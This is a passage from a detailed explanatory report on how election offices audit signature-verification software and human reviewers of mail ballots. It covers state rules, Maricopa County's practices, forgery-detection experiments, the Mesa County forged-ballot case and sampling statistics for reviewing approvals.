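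Washington also publishes more about refused signatures than approved ones. Counties must keep a record of every ballot with a missing or mismatched signature and send updates to the secretary of state within 48 hours. The secretary of state must make each record public within 24 hours of receiving it. Signatures that the software approves never enter this record, so outside observers can't use it to find wrong approvals.

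### When the county decides

Washington counties can audit their software's approvals because the secretary of state's manual allows county auditors to authorize extra reviews for quality control. Every stage of signature verification must also be open to public observation. But the manual doesn't set a sample size for these reviews or specify a result that would require the county to stop using the software. A county that wanted a procedure could use Nevada's daily schedule with a larger sample.

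Counties that describe their signature software don't always mention a check of the signatures it accepts. San Bernardino County in California tells voters that its software refers weak matches to staff, but doesn't mention any later review that could catch signatures the software accepted by mistake. The county may well do one, since the description is a short public explanation rather than a staff manual.

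Voter identification numbers could eventually add another check. In November 2026, Nevada voters decided whether to require an ID number on mail ballot envelopes, among other changes. According to KTNV's *Elections explained* (2026), the requirement could not take effect until 2028. If a state required a number, a forger would have to know it as well as copy the signature, and the election office could match it exactly against its records without judging handwriting. The office would still need to sample approvals to measure how often the software approves bad signatures.

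### The rules compared

| State and decisions sampled | Legal source | Minimum sample | How often | Reviewers | What counts as failure | Where results go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, software approvals | Secretary of state's Rule 7 | 5% | Daily | Two judges from different parties | Both would refuse an approved signature | Secretary of state, within 90 days of election day |
| Nevada, software approvals | NRS 293.269937 and NAC 293.339 | 1% | Daily | Bipartisan team | Team rejects an approved signature | County vault; secretary of state notified only of failures |
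| Utah, software and human decisions | State requirement as described in 2023 | 1% of all signatures | Each batch | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nevada, human decisions | NAC 293.336 | None set | Periodically | County clerk | Employee has an irregular acceptance or rejection rate | Secretary of state, on request |
| Washington, human refusals | RCW 29A.60.165 and the state's training manual | Statewide sample, sized by formula | At a time the secretary of state chooses | Trained staff new to the signature | Reviewer changes the original decision | Secretary of state |

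## Having people check every approval, and how accurate they are

Some election offices never let software approve a signature by itself. A person checks every envelope, and any software only sorts the signatures or displays the right images. Full review avoids the risk that a random sample will leave out a wrongly approved signature.

Reviewers still make mistakes. In the invented county with 40 wrong approvals among 20,000, reviewers who recognize half the forgeries they see would catch 20 in a full review and miss the other 20. In a 5% sample, they would catch an average of one. At CISA's limit of 30 seconds per signature, the full review would take one person 167 hours, and the sample would take a little over eight.

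The effect of a second reviewer depends on how many objections it takes to stop an envelope. Suppose two people each have a 50% chance of recognizing any forgery, independently of each other. If one objection is enough, 10 of the 40 forgeries get through. If both people have to object, as in Colorado, 30 do. Real reviewers aren't fully independent, because a forgery good enough to fool one will often fool the other, so both figures would move toward 20.

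### What Maricopa County's software did

In Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, people have checked every signature through several changes of software and management. In 2020 the county also used Verus Pro, a program from Runbeck Election Services, which processes the county's incoming mail ballots.

Accounts differ on what Maricopa County's program did. Wright (2022), writing for Arizona's attorney general in *Response to Maricopa County Recorder Stephen Richer's Emails*, said the program compared each signature with reference signatures, gave it a confidence level from 0 to 100, and put it in a "high" or "low" confidence batch. Votebeat's *Maricopa County knew its voter signature review would be scrutinized* (early 2023) describes the program as a way to sort out envelopes that might have no signature, and reports that people verified every signature in the end.

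Both accounts could be true, since an empty signature box should score close to zero. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, quoted secondhand from a contract between the county and Runbeck. Under the contract, signatures scoring 10 or more went to a "high-confidence manual signature verification queue", and the rest went to a low-confidence queue. With such a low cut-off, the low-confidence queue would probably contain mostly blanks and very poor matches. But the contract seems to date from July 2022, and a county representative denied using Verus Pro for signature verification, so this is weak evidence about 2020.

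Mittelstadt (2023) called the cut-off for high confidence "strikingly low". The word "manual" indicates that a person still had to look at signatures that scored 10. It would be alarming if the software approved all of them.

It's less clear how much the staff knew about the scores. Wright wrote that internal emails showed the county had trained staff to analyze the two kinds of batch differently, which would mean they knew which kind they had. She didn't quote the emails, and she acknowledged that the county denied the batches had influenced anyone. Her letter doesn't show that staff saw the scores of individual signatures.

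Stephen Richer, the county recorder (the official in charge of early voting), turned Verus Pro off for the 2022 elections. He told Votebeat that he didn't want to "muddy the waters" after the controversy over it. Verus Pro was still off when Votebeat and the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting published a joint investigation of the county's signature checks shortly before the November 2024 election.

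Justin Heap succeeded Richer in January 2025 and changed how people review signatures. He said teams of two people from different parties examine each signature together (Votebeat, *Arizona's Maricopa County reports higher rate of ballot rejections for mismatched signatures*, 2025). If either person objects, the signature goes to a second bipartisan team (Beck, *Recorder Justin Heap promises speedy ballot signature verifications in November*, 2026). The county's newer software shows reviewers five or more of a voter's signatures at once (Beck, *Why more Maricopa County mail ballots were rejected compared to 2022*, 2026).

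| November election | Software's part | First human look | Second look at approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Scored signatures and sorted them into batches | One worker, with one reference signature | Disputed |
| 2022 | Scoring turned off | One worker, with up to three | Random 2% |
| 2024 | Scoring turned off | One worker, usually with three | Random 2% |
| 2025 | No scoring reported | Two people from different parties | Unclear |
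| 2026 | Displayed five or more reference signatures | Two people from different parties | Unclear |

### The county's 2% sample

At least under Richer, Maricopa County rechecked a random 2% of the signatures that first-level workers approved, or 200 of every 10,000. Training slides from the county's Elections Department also describe a randomized 2% audit. This county practice checked people's work and was unrelated to either of Colorado's 2% rules.

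It is unclear when the audit began. Votebeat reported that Richer added it before the 2022 midterms. But in May 2022 Wright said the county had not supplied the results of its 2% audit from the 2020 elections, and asked for them. Either the county already had some version of the audit in 2020, or she was asking for results that didn't exist.

First-level workers must have approved about 1.27 million signatures in 2022, so the 2% sample would have been large, at roughly 25,000. If the second reviewers had found nothing wrong and made no mistakes themselves, the county could have said with 95% confidence that there were no more than about 150 wrong approvals in the whole election. The governor's race that year was decided by more than 17,000 votes, and the losing candidate, Kari Lake, was claiming that tens of thousands of signatures were forged. The county would have answered her better by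 publishing how many signatures it re-examined and how many it refused than by turning the software off.

### Seconds per signature

Full review takes many workers even when they work fast. The county had 29 temporary and four permanent staff checking signatures in 2020, and 41 temporary staff in 2022, with other employees helping when they could. Wright wrote that the county expected workers to process 500 signatures an hour, or about one every seven seconds, but Richer said workers had no quota.

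At 500 signatures an hour each, the 41 temporary workers would need about 2,600 hours in total, or 63 hours apiece, to check the roughly 1.29 million early ballots of 2022. At 30 seconds per signature, they would need more than 10,000 hours, or 262 apiece. An office that wants to check every signature carefully needs several times as many people or days.

Lake's team complained that some workers had approved a signature every second or two. For Votebeat's *Three seconds to spot fraud?* (2023), the reporter Jen Fifield tried the first-level job and sometimes approved a signature about every three seconds. She was usually confident after a glance, but nobody had told her which signatures, if any, were forged, so she couldn't check whether she was right.

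The work seems to have become faster under Heap. In the July 2026 primary, dozens of employees reviewed more than 75,000 signatures in about six hours, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *2026 Election* (2026). If 60 employees worked in pairs, each pair had less than nine seconds per signature. *Signature Verification Training with Recorder Heap*, a county bulletin, says the bipartisan teams made review nearly three times as fast. Two people looking at one screen for nine seconds may be more careful than one person looking for seven, but perhaps not if one of them tends to follow the other.

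Supervisors, who run the county's elections jointly with the recorder, have mostly worried about rejections. Heap's office rejected 5,903 ballots for mismatched signatures in November 2025, about 838 per 100,000, compared with 396 per 100,000 in the 2024 general election. Heap and his staff suggested that the all-mail election had brought in people who rarely vote by mail and had only one signature on file. After the November 2026 election, Supervisor Thomas Galvin posted questions for Heap, mainly about signature verification, including how many ballots his office had rejected for bad or missing signatures (KJZZ's *Maricopa County supervisor claims Recorder Heap skipped canvass to avoid questions* (2026)).

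Rejections are easier to check than approvals because voters can confirm that the flagged ballots were theirs. In 2022 workers flagged 18,510 envelopes for bad or missing signatures, and 15,411 of the voters confirmed their ballots, so at least 83% of the flagged ballots came from the right voter. In 2026 workers flagged 18,151 envelopes, and 11,047 of the voters, or 61%, confirmed their ballots. The drop doesn't mean that forgery increased, because the confirmation rate also depends on how hard the county tries to reach voters. Neither figure covers the signatures that reviewers accepted.

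### Experiments with known forgeries

*Signature authentication by forensic document examiners* (2001), by Moshe Kam and colleagues, reported the first controlled comparison of laypeople with forensic document examiners, who compare handwriting for courts. Each participant compared six unknown signatures with six known signatures by one person, without being told how many of the unknown ones were genuine.

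| Error | Document examiners | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a signature by somebody else | 0.49% | 6.47% |
| Refused a genuine signature | 7.05% | 26.1% |

The researchers tried three payment schemes to motivate the laypeople, but found no significant difference in the results. The laypeople's errors apparently came more from lack of skill than from lack of effort.

At the lay error rate, reviewers checking every approval would miss only two or three of the invented county's 40 wrong approvals, compared with 20 if they recognized half. But the second row of the table is a reason not to apply these rates to elections. If Maricopa's workers had refused 26.1% of genuine signatures in 2022, they would have flagged more than 330,000 envelopes instead of 18,510.

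The election workers must have had an easier task or been much more willing to accept a signature. If they were more willing, they probably also accepted more forgeries than the laypeople in the experiment did, so 6.47% looks too low for a real election, although training might lower the rate.

Other experiments also found that specialists outperform laypeople, but the lay error rate varies widely with the task. In *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997), participants tried to match documents by unknown writers with documents in a database. Nonprofessionals wrongly matched 38.3% of the documents, and professionals 6.5%. That task involved longer handwriting samples and many possible writers, whereas an election worker has one signature and one voter to consider.

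Kam, Abichandani and Hewett (2015), in *Simulation Detection in Handwritten Documents by Forensic Document Examiners*, tested 19 examiners and 26 laypeople on documents in which one person might have imitated another's writing. The examiners made fewer errors and never called genuine writing an imitation. *How signature complexity affects expert and lay ability*, a later experiment, found that novices also had trouble with disguised signatures, which people deliberately write differently from their usual ones. The paper cautions that its error rates may not match those in real casework. Disguise is a minor problem in elections because few voters have any reason to make their own signature look false.

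Election workers fall between the laypeople and the document examiners in these experiments. In Maricopa, everybody who reviewed signatures in 2024 took an eight-hour forensics class, and temporary workers had two more days of training, which is far more than the laypeople had but far less than a document examiner has. Training probably matters, because the 1997 experiment included trainee examiners and their results differed from those of both other groups. But those trainees were preparing for a career, so their results are a poor guide to what temporary workers learn in three days.

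Participants in Kam's 2001 study also had six known signatures to compare, while a first-level worker in Maricopa had one in 2020 and up to three in 2022. With only one, a reviewer can't tell whether an odd letter is a sign of forgery or something the voter often does. Fifield told county officials that having only one signature to compare would make her nervous.

Forgeries are also much rarer in elections than in experiments. A reviewer who has accepted 2,000 genuine signatures in a row may stop expecting a forgery, while a participant in a forgery experiment looks for one from the start. An election office could test whether this affects accuracy by mixing known forgeries into reviewers' ordinary work at a low rate, without telling them when.

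### Washington's review of 7,257 signatures

The Washington State Auditor's Office, in *Evaluating Washington's Ballot Rejection Rates* (2022), checked real signature decisions from the 2020 general election. The auditors drew a random sample of 7,257 envelopes from 16 counties that handled 86.8% of the state's ballots. The sample included both signatures the counties had accepted and signatures they had rejected as mismatches.

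The auditors first ran the sample through Parascript's software. If the software classified a signature as genuine and the county had accepted it, they counted the county's decision as correct without examining the signature themselves. They examined the signatures for which the software's result differed from the county's decision or the software flagged a possible forgery. The reviewers had taken the same State Patrol training as county staff.

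At least two auditors looked at each of these signatures. In 542 cases at least one of them disagreed with the county, and in 201 of those a majority did. Two experienced employees of the secretary of state then examined the 201 signatures and agreed with the auditors on 158. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the auditors estimated that 98.7% of county decisions were appropriate.

This is a good result for the counties, but 1.3% of the 3.6 million decisions is about 47,000. Washington rejected fewer than 30,000 ballots in that election, not counting late ones. Even if every rejection was doubtful, roughly 17,000 of the doubtful decisions must have been acceptances, or about one in every 200 accepted signatures. In Colorado's 2022 pilot audit, reviewers objected to an acceptance in about one review in 400, so the two results are reasonably close.

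Most of the 17,000 were probably untidy signatures by the right voter rather than forgeries. Like other audits that compare images, this one measured how often trained people agree, not who signed. Its figure may slightly overstate accuracy, because a forgery that both the county and the software accepted counted as a correct acceptance. For the same reason, the review can't measure how often software wrongly approves signatures.

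The secretary of state's employees overruled the auditors in 43 of 201 cases, more than a fifth, and sometimes disagreed with each other. Some county reviewers said they looked for at least three similarities, while others couldn't say how many they needed.

Requiring a person to check every signature doesn't ensure that every office applies the same standard. After allowing for age, race, income and other factors, the auditors estimated that ballots in two counties were 18 times as likely to be rejected for a mismatched signature as ballots in another county. Counties with low rejection rates were more willing to accept inconclusive signatures. Rates also differed in Arizona in 2022, when Cochise County rejected 0.67% of mail ballots for mismatches and Maricopa County rejected 0.14%.

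Rejection rates for bad or missing signatures also differed by age and race. Washington's counties rejected 2.68% of ballots from voters aged 18 to 21, compared with 0.17% from those 65 and over. The estimated rates were 2.49% for Black voters and 0.63% for white voters. The auditors found no evidence of bias in individual decisions, but they couldn't explain the racial gap. Cascade PBS (2023) reported that University of Washington researchers later surveyed voters whose ballots had failed in 2022. Asking voters finds wrongful rejections better than comparing signature images again, but it can't find forgeries that counties accepted.

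### The stolen ballots in Mesa County

In October 2024, two women in Mesa County, Colorado, one of them a mail carrier, intercepted ballots before they reached voters and returned them with forged signatures on the envelopes. According to an arrest affidavit described by Denver7 (2024), they wanted to test whether the county would catch the forgeries.

County officials initially identified 12 stolen ballots. They counted three and stopped eight. Hanson (2024), in *12 Colorado mail ballots were stolen and filled out*, reported that the remaining one was nearly counted too, but the voter contacted the clerk after getting an electronic message that the county had accepted a ballot the voter had never received.

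An election judge, not the software, accepted the three forged signatures on ballots that were counted. In *How three fraudulent ballots got through the mail-in voting process*, Mesa County clerk Bobbie Gross told Hall and Leuallen that the software had set aside all 12 envelopes and one judge had then accepted three. The secretary of state's office gave the same account of the three ballots in KSUT's *What we know about the voter fraud scheme in Mesa County* (2024), and The Colorado Sun (2024) also reported that the software had flagged them. The county moved the judge to other work.

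The software's record of 12 out of 12 is encouraging. The program was strict and, by Gross's estimate, referred about half of all early envelopes, but referring half at random would have had only a one in 4,096 chance of picking out all 12.

However, officials found the scheme partly by examining envelopes that had already failed the signature check. They would have been less likely to notice another forgery if the software had approved it. Gross said the county was rechecking all its ballots and had found no more after covering about 60% of them. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Mesa County Postal Worker Sentenced in Connection to 2024 Ballot Fraud* (2025) later reported 16 stolen ballots, so the result for the first 12 may be incomplete.

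The human reviewers did worse, letting through at least three of 12 forgeries (25%), though with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The judge was working alone and, according to Gross, had fewer reference signatures than the two-person teams that handle doubtful cases. Forgeries were also extremely rare in the judge's queue. If the software had referred half of the roughly 30,000 envelopes received by then, about one signature in 1,250 was a known forgery.

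Colorado's 5% sample of software approvals could not have included these three ballots, because the software never approved them. A random 2% sample of human decisions, the share Colorado adopted in 2025, would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them.

Comparing the envelopes with one another helped expose the scheme. When staff looked back at the signatures they had rejected, at least some appeared to be in the same handwriting. A reviewer who sees only one voter's signatures at a time can easily miss this, and splitting the work among many people makes it even harder to notice. Software could search for similar handwriting across different voters' envelopes, with people checking what it finds. Messages to voters also helped, and they work no matter how good the forgery is.

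The mail carrier pleaded guilty to identity theft and forgery, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced her to five years in prison.

### Whether reviewers defer to the software

A reviewer who knows that software has approved a signature may trust the software too much and look less carefully, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. This would undermine full review, because reviewers would look at every signature but mostly confirm the software's decisions.

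Wright raised this concern about Maricopa. She found it hard to believe that staff could ignore a "high confidence" label, whatever the county said. Her suspicion is reasonable, but she hadn't measured the effect. Workers initially flagged just over 1% of signatures as mismatches both in 2020, before Maricopa turned off the software, and in 2022, after it had done so. This comparison doesn't show whether the label influenced staff, because by 2022 the county had also changed the training, the staffing and the number of reference signatures.

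The effect could let more forgeries through without the office noticing. Suppose reviewers in the invented county recognize half of the 40 forgeries when they don't know the software's decision, but only 30% when they do. The number that get through would rise from 20 to 28. The reviewers would also reject fewer genuine signatures, so the office would have fewer voters to contact and might think the process had improved.

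In Mesa County, the judge who accepted the three forgeries was checking envelopes that the software had failed to match. The software had failed to match about half of all early envelopes, and nearly all of those were fine, so the judge had little reason to treat a referral as a warning.

Hiding the software's decision takes little effort and should help if reviewers tend to defer to it. As with Colorado's test at the start of an election, the office would also have to mix in some referrals. It should hide any earlier human decision too, since people may defer to a colleague as readily as to a machine. For the same reason, two reviewers should record their answers separately before discussing a signature.

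Until 2025, images of older envelopes in Maricopa County could show reviewers a voter's party. The county Recorder's Office announced in *Recorder Heap Announces New Transparency Measure* (2025) that the county would remove party and personal details from May of that year. The purpose was to let observers into the room without violating voters' privacy, but the change also stops reviewers from using party details in those images to favor one party's voters.

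Hiding scores keeps reviewers from using them to decide where to spend their time. If they have seven seconds per signature on average, they might do better to spend three on an obvious match and 30 on a doubtful one. An office could keep scores hidden and still get most of this benefit by automatically sending doubtful signatures to a second reviewer after the first has decided.

An office can run a simple experiment to measure how much reviewers defer to the software. It gives the same mixture of genuine signatures and known forgeries to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, and tells only one group that the software approved them all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of forgeries caught, the office would need nearly 400 decisions about forgeries from each group. Twenty reviewers per group judging 20 forgeries each would just meet that minimum, but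 the office should collect more because some reviewers are consistently better than others.

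## Checking the least certain approvals first

One person would need 167 hours to check all 20,000 approvals in the invented county. If the office has time to check only 1,000, it can draw them at random or start with the lowest scores, which is called targeted review. Targeted review makes sense if signatures that barely passed are more likely to have been wrongly approved than those that passed easily. The office may find many more wrong approvals for the same work, but it won't know how many remain among the approvals nobody checked.

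### How a targeted review works

Suppose the county's threshold is 40, and 1,000 of its 20,000 approvals scored from 40 to 44. A targeted review could go like this:

1. The office lists the approvals with their scores and sorts them from lowest to highest.
2. It chooses a band just above the threshold, here 40 to 44, and keeps those ballots in their envelopes for now.
3. People compare each signature in the band with the voter's reference signatures, preferably without seeing the scores.
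4. The office divides the number of signatures they refuse by the number they reviewed. If the result is above a limit it set in advance, it raises the threshold to 45, so that people examine any later signature that scores from 40 to 44.
5. It reviews the next band, 45 to 49, in the same way, and stops when a band falls below the limit.

If reviewers rejected 24 of the 1,000 signatures, the error rate in the band would be 2.4%. An office with a limit of 1% would raise the threshold. For every 20,000 signatures the software used to approve, staff would then examine another 1,000, which would take one person just over eight hours.

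An office that reviews the whole band at every election has in effect raised its threshold to 45, because a person looks at every signature that scores lower. It could save time by checking a random sample of the band and raising the threshold only if the sample contains too many errors.

The signatures just below the threshold are also useful, and they require no extra review because people have already examined them. If staff reject 3% of signatures scoring 35 to 39 and 10% of those scoring 20 to 24, the scores probably rank signatures sensibly. If staff reject about the same share at every score, checking the lowest-scoring approvals first is unlikely to achieve much.

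Not every county can change its threshold. In 2020, officials in each of 29 counties that used Parascript's software could set their own minimum score, according to the Reuters story *Bleary-eyed U.S. election officials turn to signature-verifying software in mail-in surge*, published by Lincoln Daily News. Washington sets the threshold for its counties, so a county there would have to take the problem to the state.

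An office could also calculate the threshold instead of adjusting it band by band. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) derives a rule for software that compares people's images. The rule limits how often the software accepts a pair from two different people, but the software approves nothing if the office has sample images from too few people. By the paper's formula, a 1% limit requires sample images from about 400 people, and a 0.1% limit about 4,000. The rule is based on comparisons between different people's ordinary images, so it wouldn't limit how often the software approves a deliberate imitation.

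### Few offices describe one

No election office appears to have published a written procedure for targeted review of the least certain approvals. San Bernardino County, which explains its scoring more openly than most, sends ballots whose signatures score 45% or higher on to be counted "without further review". People check the signatures that score lower, but one that scores 45% gets no more scrutiny than one that scores 95%.

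Washoe County's *Automatic Signature Verification* explains the process in Nevada's second-largest county, which includes Reno. It describes a confidence threshold and the daily 1% sample that Nevada requires, but doesn't mention looking more closely at low scores. Clark County could do so, since Hill reported that its program gives every signature a score.

Maricopa County came closest to checking the least certain approvals first in 2020, when its software sorted signatures by score before people checked them all. But Mittelstadt quotes a county official's email saying that signatures were marked as accepted unless they scored "lower than 10". A cut-off that low can't separate doubtful signatures from good ones.

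The law may partly explain why targeted review is so rare. Colorado and Nevada require random samples, so a county there would have to check the lowest-scoring approvals in addition to its daily random audit.

### Why 24 errors can be misleading

A random sample of 1,000 approvals from the invented county contains two of the 40 wrong approvals on average. If the 1,000 lowest-scoring approvals contained 60% of the wrong ones, reviewers who checked them without making mistakes would find 24, 12 times as many as in the random sample. The 60% is an assumption, because nobody has published the real figure for any county. The office could pull all 24 ballots if it had kept them in their envelopes.

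The advantage of targeted review depends entirely on that 60%. If scores above the threshold were unrelated to whether an approval was wrong, the 1,000 lowest-scoring approvals would contain 5% of the errors, or two, and targeted review would do no better than random sampling. If wrong approvals tended to score higher than good ones, it would do worse.

The office also can't use the result to estimate its overall error rate, because it chose those 1,000 approvals expecting them to have more errors than the rest. The review found 24 errors, a rate of 2.4%. Applying that rate to all 20,000 approvals would give an estimate of 480 errors, when there are only 40.

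The review proves very little about the total number of bad approvals without assumptions about the unchecked ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking the output of AI models, calculates the range of results that fit the checked items, whatever the unchecked ones turn out to be. In the invented county, the total could be anywhere from 24, if the other 19,000 approvals were all good, to 19,024, if they were all bad. Targeted review alone can't rule out the higher figure, even though nobody would believe it.

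If reviewers find no errors in the 1,000 lowest-scoring approvals, the result is just as hard to interpret, because the software may be excellent or its errors may all be among approvals with higher scores.

### How well scores rank errors

Among wrongly approved signatures, careful forgeries are the most likely to have high scores. A signature traced from a good copy may look more like the reference signature than the voter's own hurried signature would. The tracing could score 80, for example, when the voter's own signature would have scored 42. A county worried about tracing could also review a few of the signatures with the highest scores, though an almost perfect match will usually be genuine.

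The way developers train signature software may make this worse. *A Prototypical Signature Approach for Writer-Independent Offline Signature Verification* (de Moura, Sabourin and Cruz, 2026) explains that real forgeries are rarely available, so developers usually train programs to tell a person's signature from other people's genuine ones. This training prepares a program better for spotting a spouse who signed the wrong envelope than for spotting an imitation. The researchers instead built training examples from summaries of genuine signatures, which improved the detection of skilled forgeries. They worked with scanned signatures, the kind elections need to check, but did not test a county's software.

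Published accuracy figures don't show how well scores rank errors either. *GAFSV-Net* (2026), which tests a program on signatures written with a stylus, reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the program accepts forgeries as often as it rejects genuine signatures. This rate describes only one threshold, probably not the one a county uses. Two programs with the same equal error rate could also score their wrong approvals differently. One might score most of them just above the county's threshold, while the other might spread them evenly up to 100.

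There is even less evidence about the programs that counties actually use. VentureBeat's *Automatic signature verification software threatens to disenfranchise U.S. voters* reported in 2020 that benchmarks were "hard to come by". Parascript's *SignatureXpert.AI* now cites a study in a Colorado county that, according to the company, confirmed its program's accuracy. As the company describes it, the program accepted signatures that met a preset threshold and sent the rest to a person. A study like that can measure errors on each side of the threshold, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the approvals closest to the threshold were the most likely to be wrong.

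In other fields, a program's confidence can be a weak guide to its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compared how often language models, the programs behind chatbots, misclassified each item with how difficult they rated it. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. The models also rated almost everything as easy, and one put all 250 items in the two lowest difficulty levels.

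Signature scores may well be more informative, since they come from measuring the images rather than from a program's estimate of how hard the task was. But they could cluster in the same way. If 5,000 approvals shared the lowest passing score, an office that wanted to review the lowest 1,000 would have to pick them at random from the 5,000.

A county can test the ranking with known forgeries. If its software approves 4% of them, 1,000 forgeries would produce about 40 wrong approvals, and the county could count how many scored just above the threshold. The 60% assumption might be too low for signatures by another household member and far too high for tracings, so the county should count the two separately.

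### Adding a random sample

An office can look hardest at the low scores and still estimate its total errors if it also draws a random sample from the rest. It counts the errors in each group separately and gives each error a weight:

estimated wrong approvals = the sum, over all groups, of errors found × (group size ÷ number reviewed)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* uses the same kind of estimate and shows that the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities, since they only sort items into groups. The office has to draw at random within each group unless it reviews the whole group. Poor scores make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate.

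Suppose the invented county reviews its 800 lowest-scoring approvals and a random 200 of the other 19,200. In line with the earlier assumption, suppose also that the lowest 800 contain 21 of the 40 wrong approvals. The office counts each error in this group once, because it reviewed the whole group, and each error in the random sample 96 times, because each sampled signature represents 96 approvals.

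Suppose reviewers find 21 errors in the low group. Each error they find in the random sample adds 96 to the estimate. About 82% of the time, the random sample would contain no errors and the estimate would be 21. The rest of the time, it would be 117 or more. Over many elections the estimates would average 40, which is correct, but no single election could produce an estimate near 40.

Even when the random sample contains no errors, it is too small to rule out about 285 wrong approvals among the 19,200. The table shows the trade-off among four ways to allocate 1,000 reviews. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the estimate, roughly how far it tends to be from the true total of 40.

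| Signatures reviewed | Wrong approvals found, on average | Typical error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 2 | 28 |
| The lowest 1,000 | 24 | No estimate possible |
| The lowest 800, and 200 at random from the rest | 21 | 43 |
| 220 at random from the lowest 1,000, and 780 at random from the rest | 6 | 21 |

The 800 and 200 split finds ten times as many errors as an ordinary random sample but gives a worse estimate. The estimate is best when only about 220 reviews go to the low scores. Although the low-score group has more than half the errors, the other group is 19 times as large, so a small mistake in estimating its error rate has a big effect on the total.

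*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies the same logic to auditing dataset labels, directing reviews toward groups that are both large and uncertain. It also addresses a problem with checking results repeatedly, as daily audits do. If a clerk calculates an ordinary 95% interval every day for three weeks, the chance that at least one is wrong is well over 5%. The paper uses intervals that stay reliable however often the auditor looks, so the auditor can stop once the estimate is precise enough.

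Sorting approvals into groups doesn't help much unless a county samples some groups more heavily than others. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides items by confidence score into groups of equal size, and one version of its method samples each group in proportion to its size. If the invented county made 20 groups of 1,000 and reviewed 50 from each, it would still find two errors on average, and its estimate would be less than 1% more precise than without the groups.

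The gain can also disappear when the sample is small. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) compared random and grouped samples for checking a program that classifies photographs. The two were about equally accurate with 200 checks, but with 1,000, grouping the photographs by the program's answers cut the error by about a quarter. Grouping them by brightness worked almost as well, so a county might try grouping envelopes by scan quality.

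The simplest mixed design for a Colorado county is to keep the 5% random sample that the law requires and also review the 800 approvals with the lowest scores. The county would find about 22 of the 40 wrong approvals, and the typical error of its estimate would fall from 28 to 19. The extra reviews would take one person less than seven hours, or a pair of judges about 13 hours of combined staff time.

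Colorado's clerks faced a similar choice when auditing decisions made by people. The random sample in their 2022 pilot audit contained far more accepted signatures than rejected ones, and CCCA asked whether auditors should check more of the rejected ones. They can, provided they record how many signatures of each kind there were and weight the results. Utah officials reviewing Utah County's 2024 primary took a random sample of signature decisions and also looked closely at particular employees. They found that some staff had been "too strict" (McKellar, 2024, *State election review finds high signature rejection rates*).

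To calculate a weighted estimate, Clark County would only need to split the two totals in its daily report by group and add the number of signatures that reviewers refused in each group.

### Voters with poor reference signatures

Besides using scores, an office could concentrate on approvals for voters whose reference signatures are old, few in number or electronically captured, if the software makes more mistakes with those signatures.

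Some voters have more trouble getting a genuine signature accepted. Votebeat (2024) described a voter in Gilbert, Arizona, who learned weeks later that officials had rejected his ballot after comparing his signature with an electronic scribble. The Center for Civic Design's *Voting by mail and the impact of signatures for voters with disabilities* found that many people with disabilities can't produce a consistent signature.

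The age gap that Washington's auditors found in 2020 also appears over a longer period. University of Washington researchers put the rejection rate from 2020 to 2024 at roughly 4% for voters aged 18 to 25 and less than 1% for those aged 66 or over. Slides from the same research, *Understanding trends in challenged and rejected mailed ballots*, show that in general elections counties rejected 0.96% of Hispanic voters' ballots for mismatched signatures, 0.94% of Asian voters', 0.79% of Black voters' and 0.50% of white voters'. The researchers inferred each voter's race, so these rates are approximate.

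All of this evidence concerns refusals, so it doesn't show whether software wrongly approves more signatures in these groups. Wrong approvals might be rarer, because a poor reference signature lowers the score of nearly everything compared with it, including forgeries. But they might be more common when the reference is a simple electronic scribble, which may have so little detail that almost any other scribble resembles it.

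Having more reference signatures for a voter could make an approval more or less reliable, depending on how the program uses them. The program in *GAFSV-Net* averages a voter's reference signatures before comparing, so an extra one should make the average more reliable. If a program instead compared the envelope with each reference signature and kept the best score, a forger would have more chances to match as signatures were added.

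Until someone measures this, sampling these groups more heavily is a precaution with little downside. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 approvals are for voters with a single electronic reference signature. The county could review 400 of them and 600 of the other 18,000, counting each error it finds as 5 in the first group and 30 in the second. If half of the 40 wrong approvals were in the small group, the county would find between four and five on average, instead of the two it would find in a simple random sample of 1,000. If the errors were spread evenly, it would still find two on average, but the typical error of its estimate would rise from 28 to about 33 wrong approvals.

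Colorado counties could start with the state's August list of young voters and voters with few reference signatures. Some offices are also trying to reduce the number of uncertain approvals. In 2025, Pierce County, Washington, asked all voters aged 18 to 26 for new signatures, according to *Pierce County Auditor asks young voters to update their signatures* (Sanford, 2025).

The results would need careful reading, because reviewers may also be more likely to refuse genuine signatures from these voters. If reviewers objected to ten approvals in the small group, the software might have made ten mistakes, or ten young voters might have changed how they sign. Reviewers may also treat some groups more strictly than others. In *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter-Side Factors?*, Herndon, Oskooii and Rios (2026) tested whether racial gaps in Washington's signature rejections come from voters or from the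 people who evaluate signatures. Any gap caused by evaluators could reappear in an audit that uses the same staff. The UCLA Voting Rights Project has asked California's legislature to require county audits of rejection and cure rates by race and ethnicity, but those audits would not cover approvals.

A county can get part of the answer without reviewers by using the test that compares envelopes with the wrong voters' reference signatures. Sorting the test's approvals by the age, number and type of those references would show which ones lead the software to approve other people's ordinary signatures.

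## What to do when the audit finds a wrong approval

Since August 2021, a Colorado county has had to stop using its signature software and notify the Secretary of State if two election judges agree that they would have refused a signature it approved. The rule is much less clear about what happens to that ballot, or to the thousands of others the software has already approved. County clerks had a similar question about their pilot audit of human decisions in 2022, when CCCA listed "What happens when a discrepancy is discovered?" among their concerns.

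### Confirming the finding

In Colorado the two judges' refusal is enough to stop the software, so the county has to confirm the finding while the software is off. The county should first check for simple mistakes. The judges may have opened the wrong voter's record, the camera may have cut off half the signature, or another member of the household may have signed the envelope. A second pair of judges could then look at the signature without knowing what the first pair decided.

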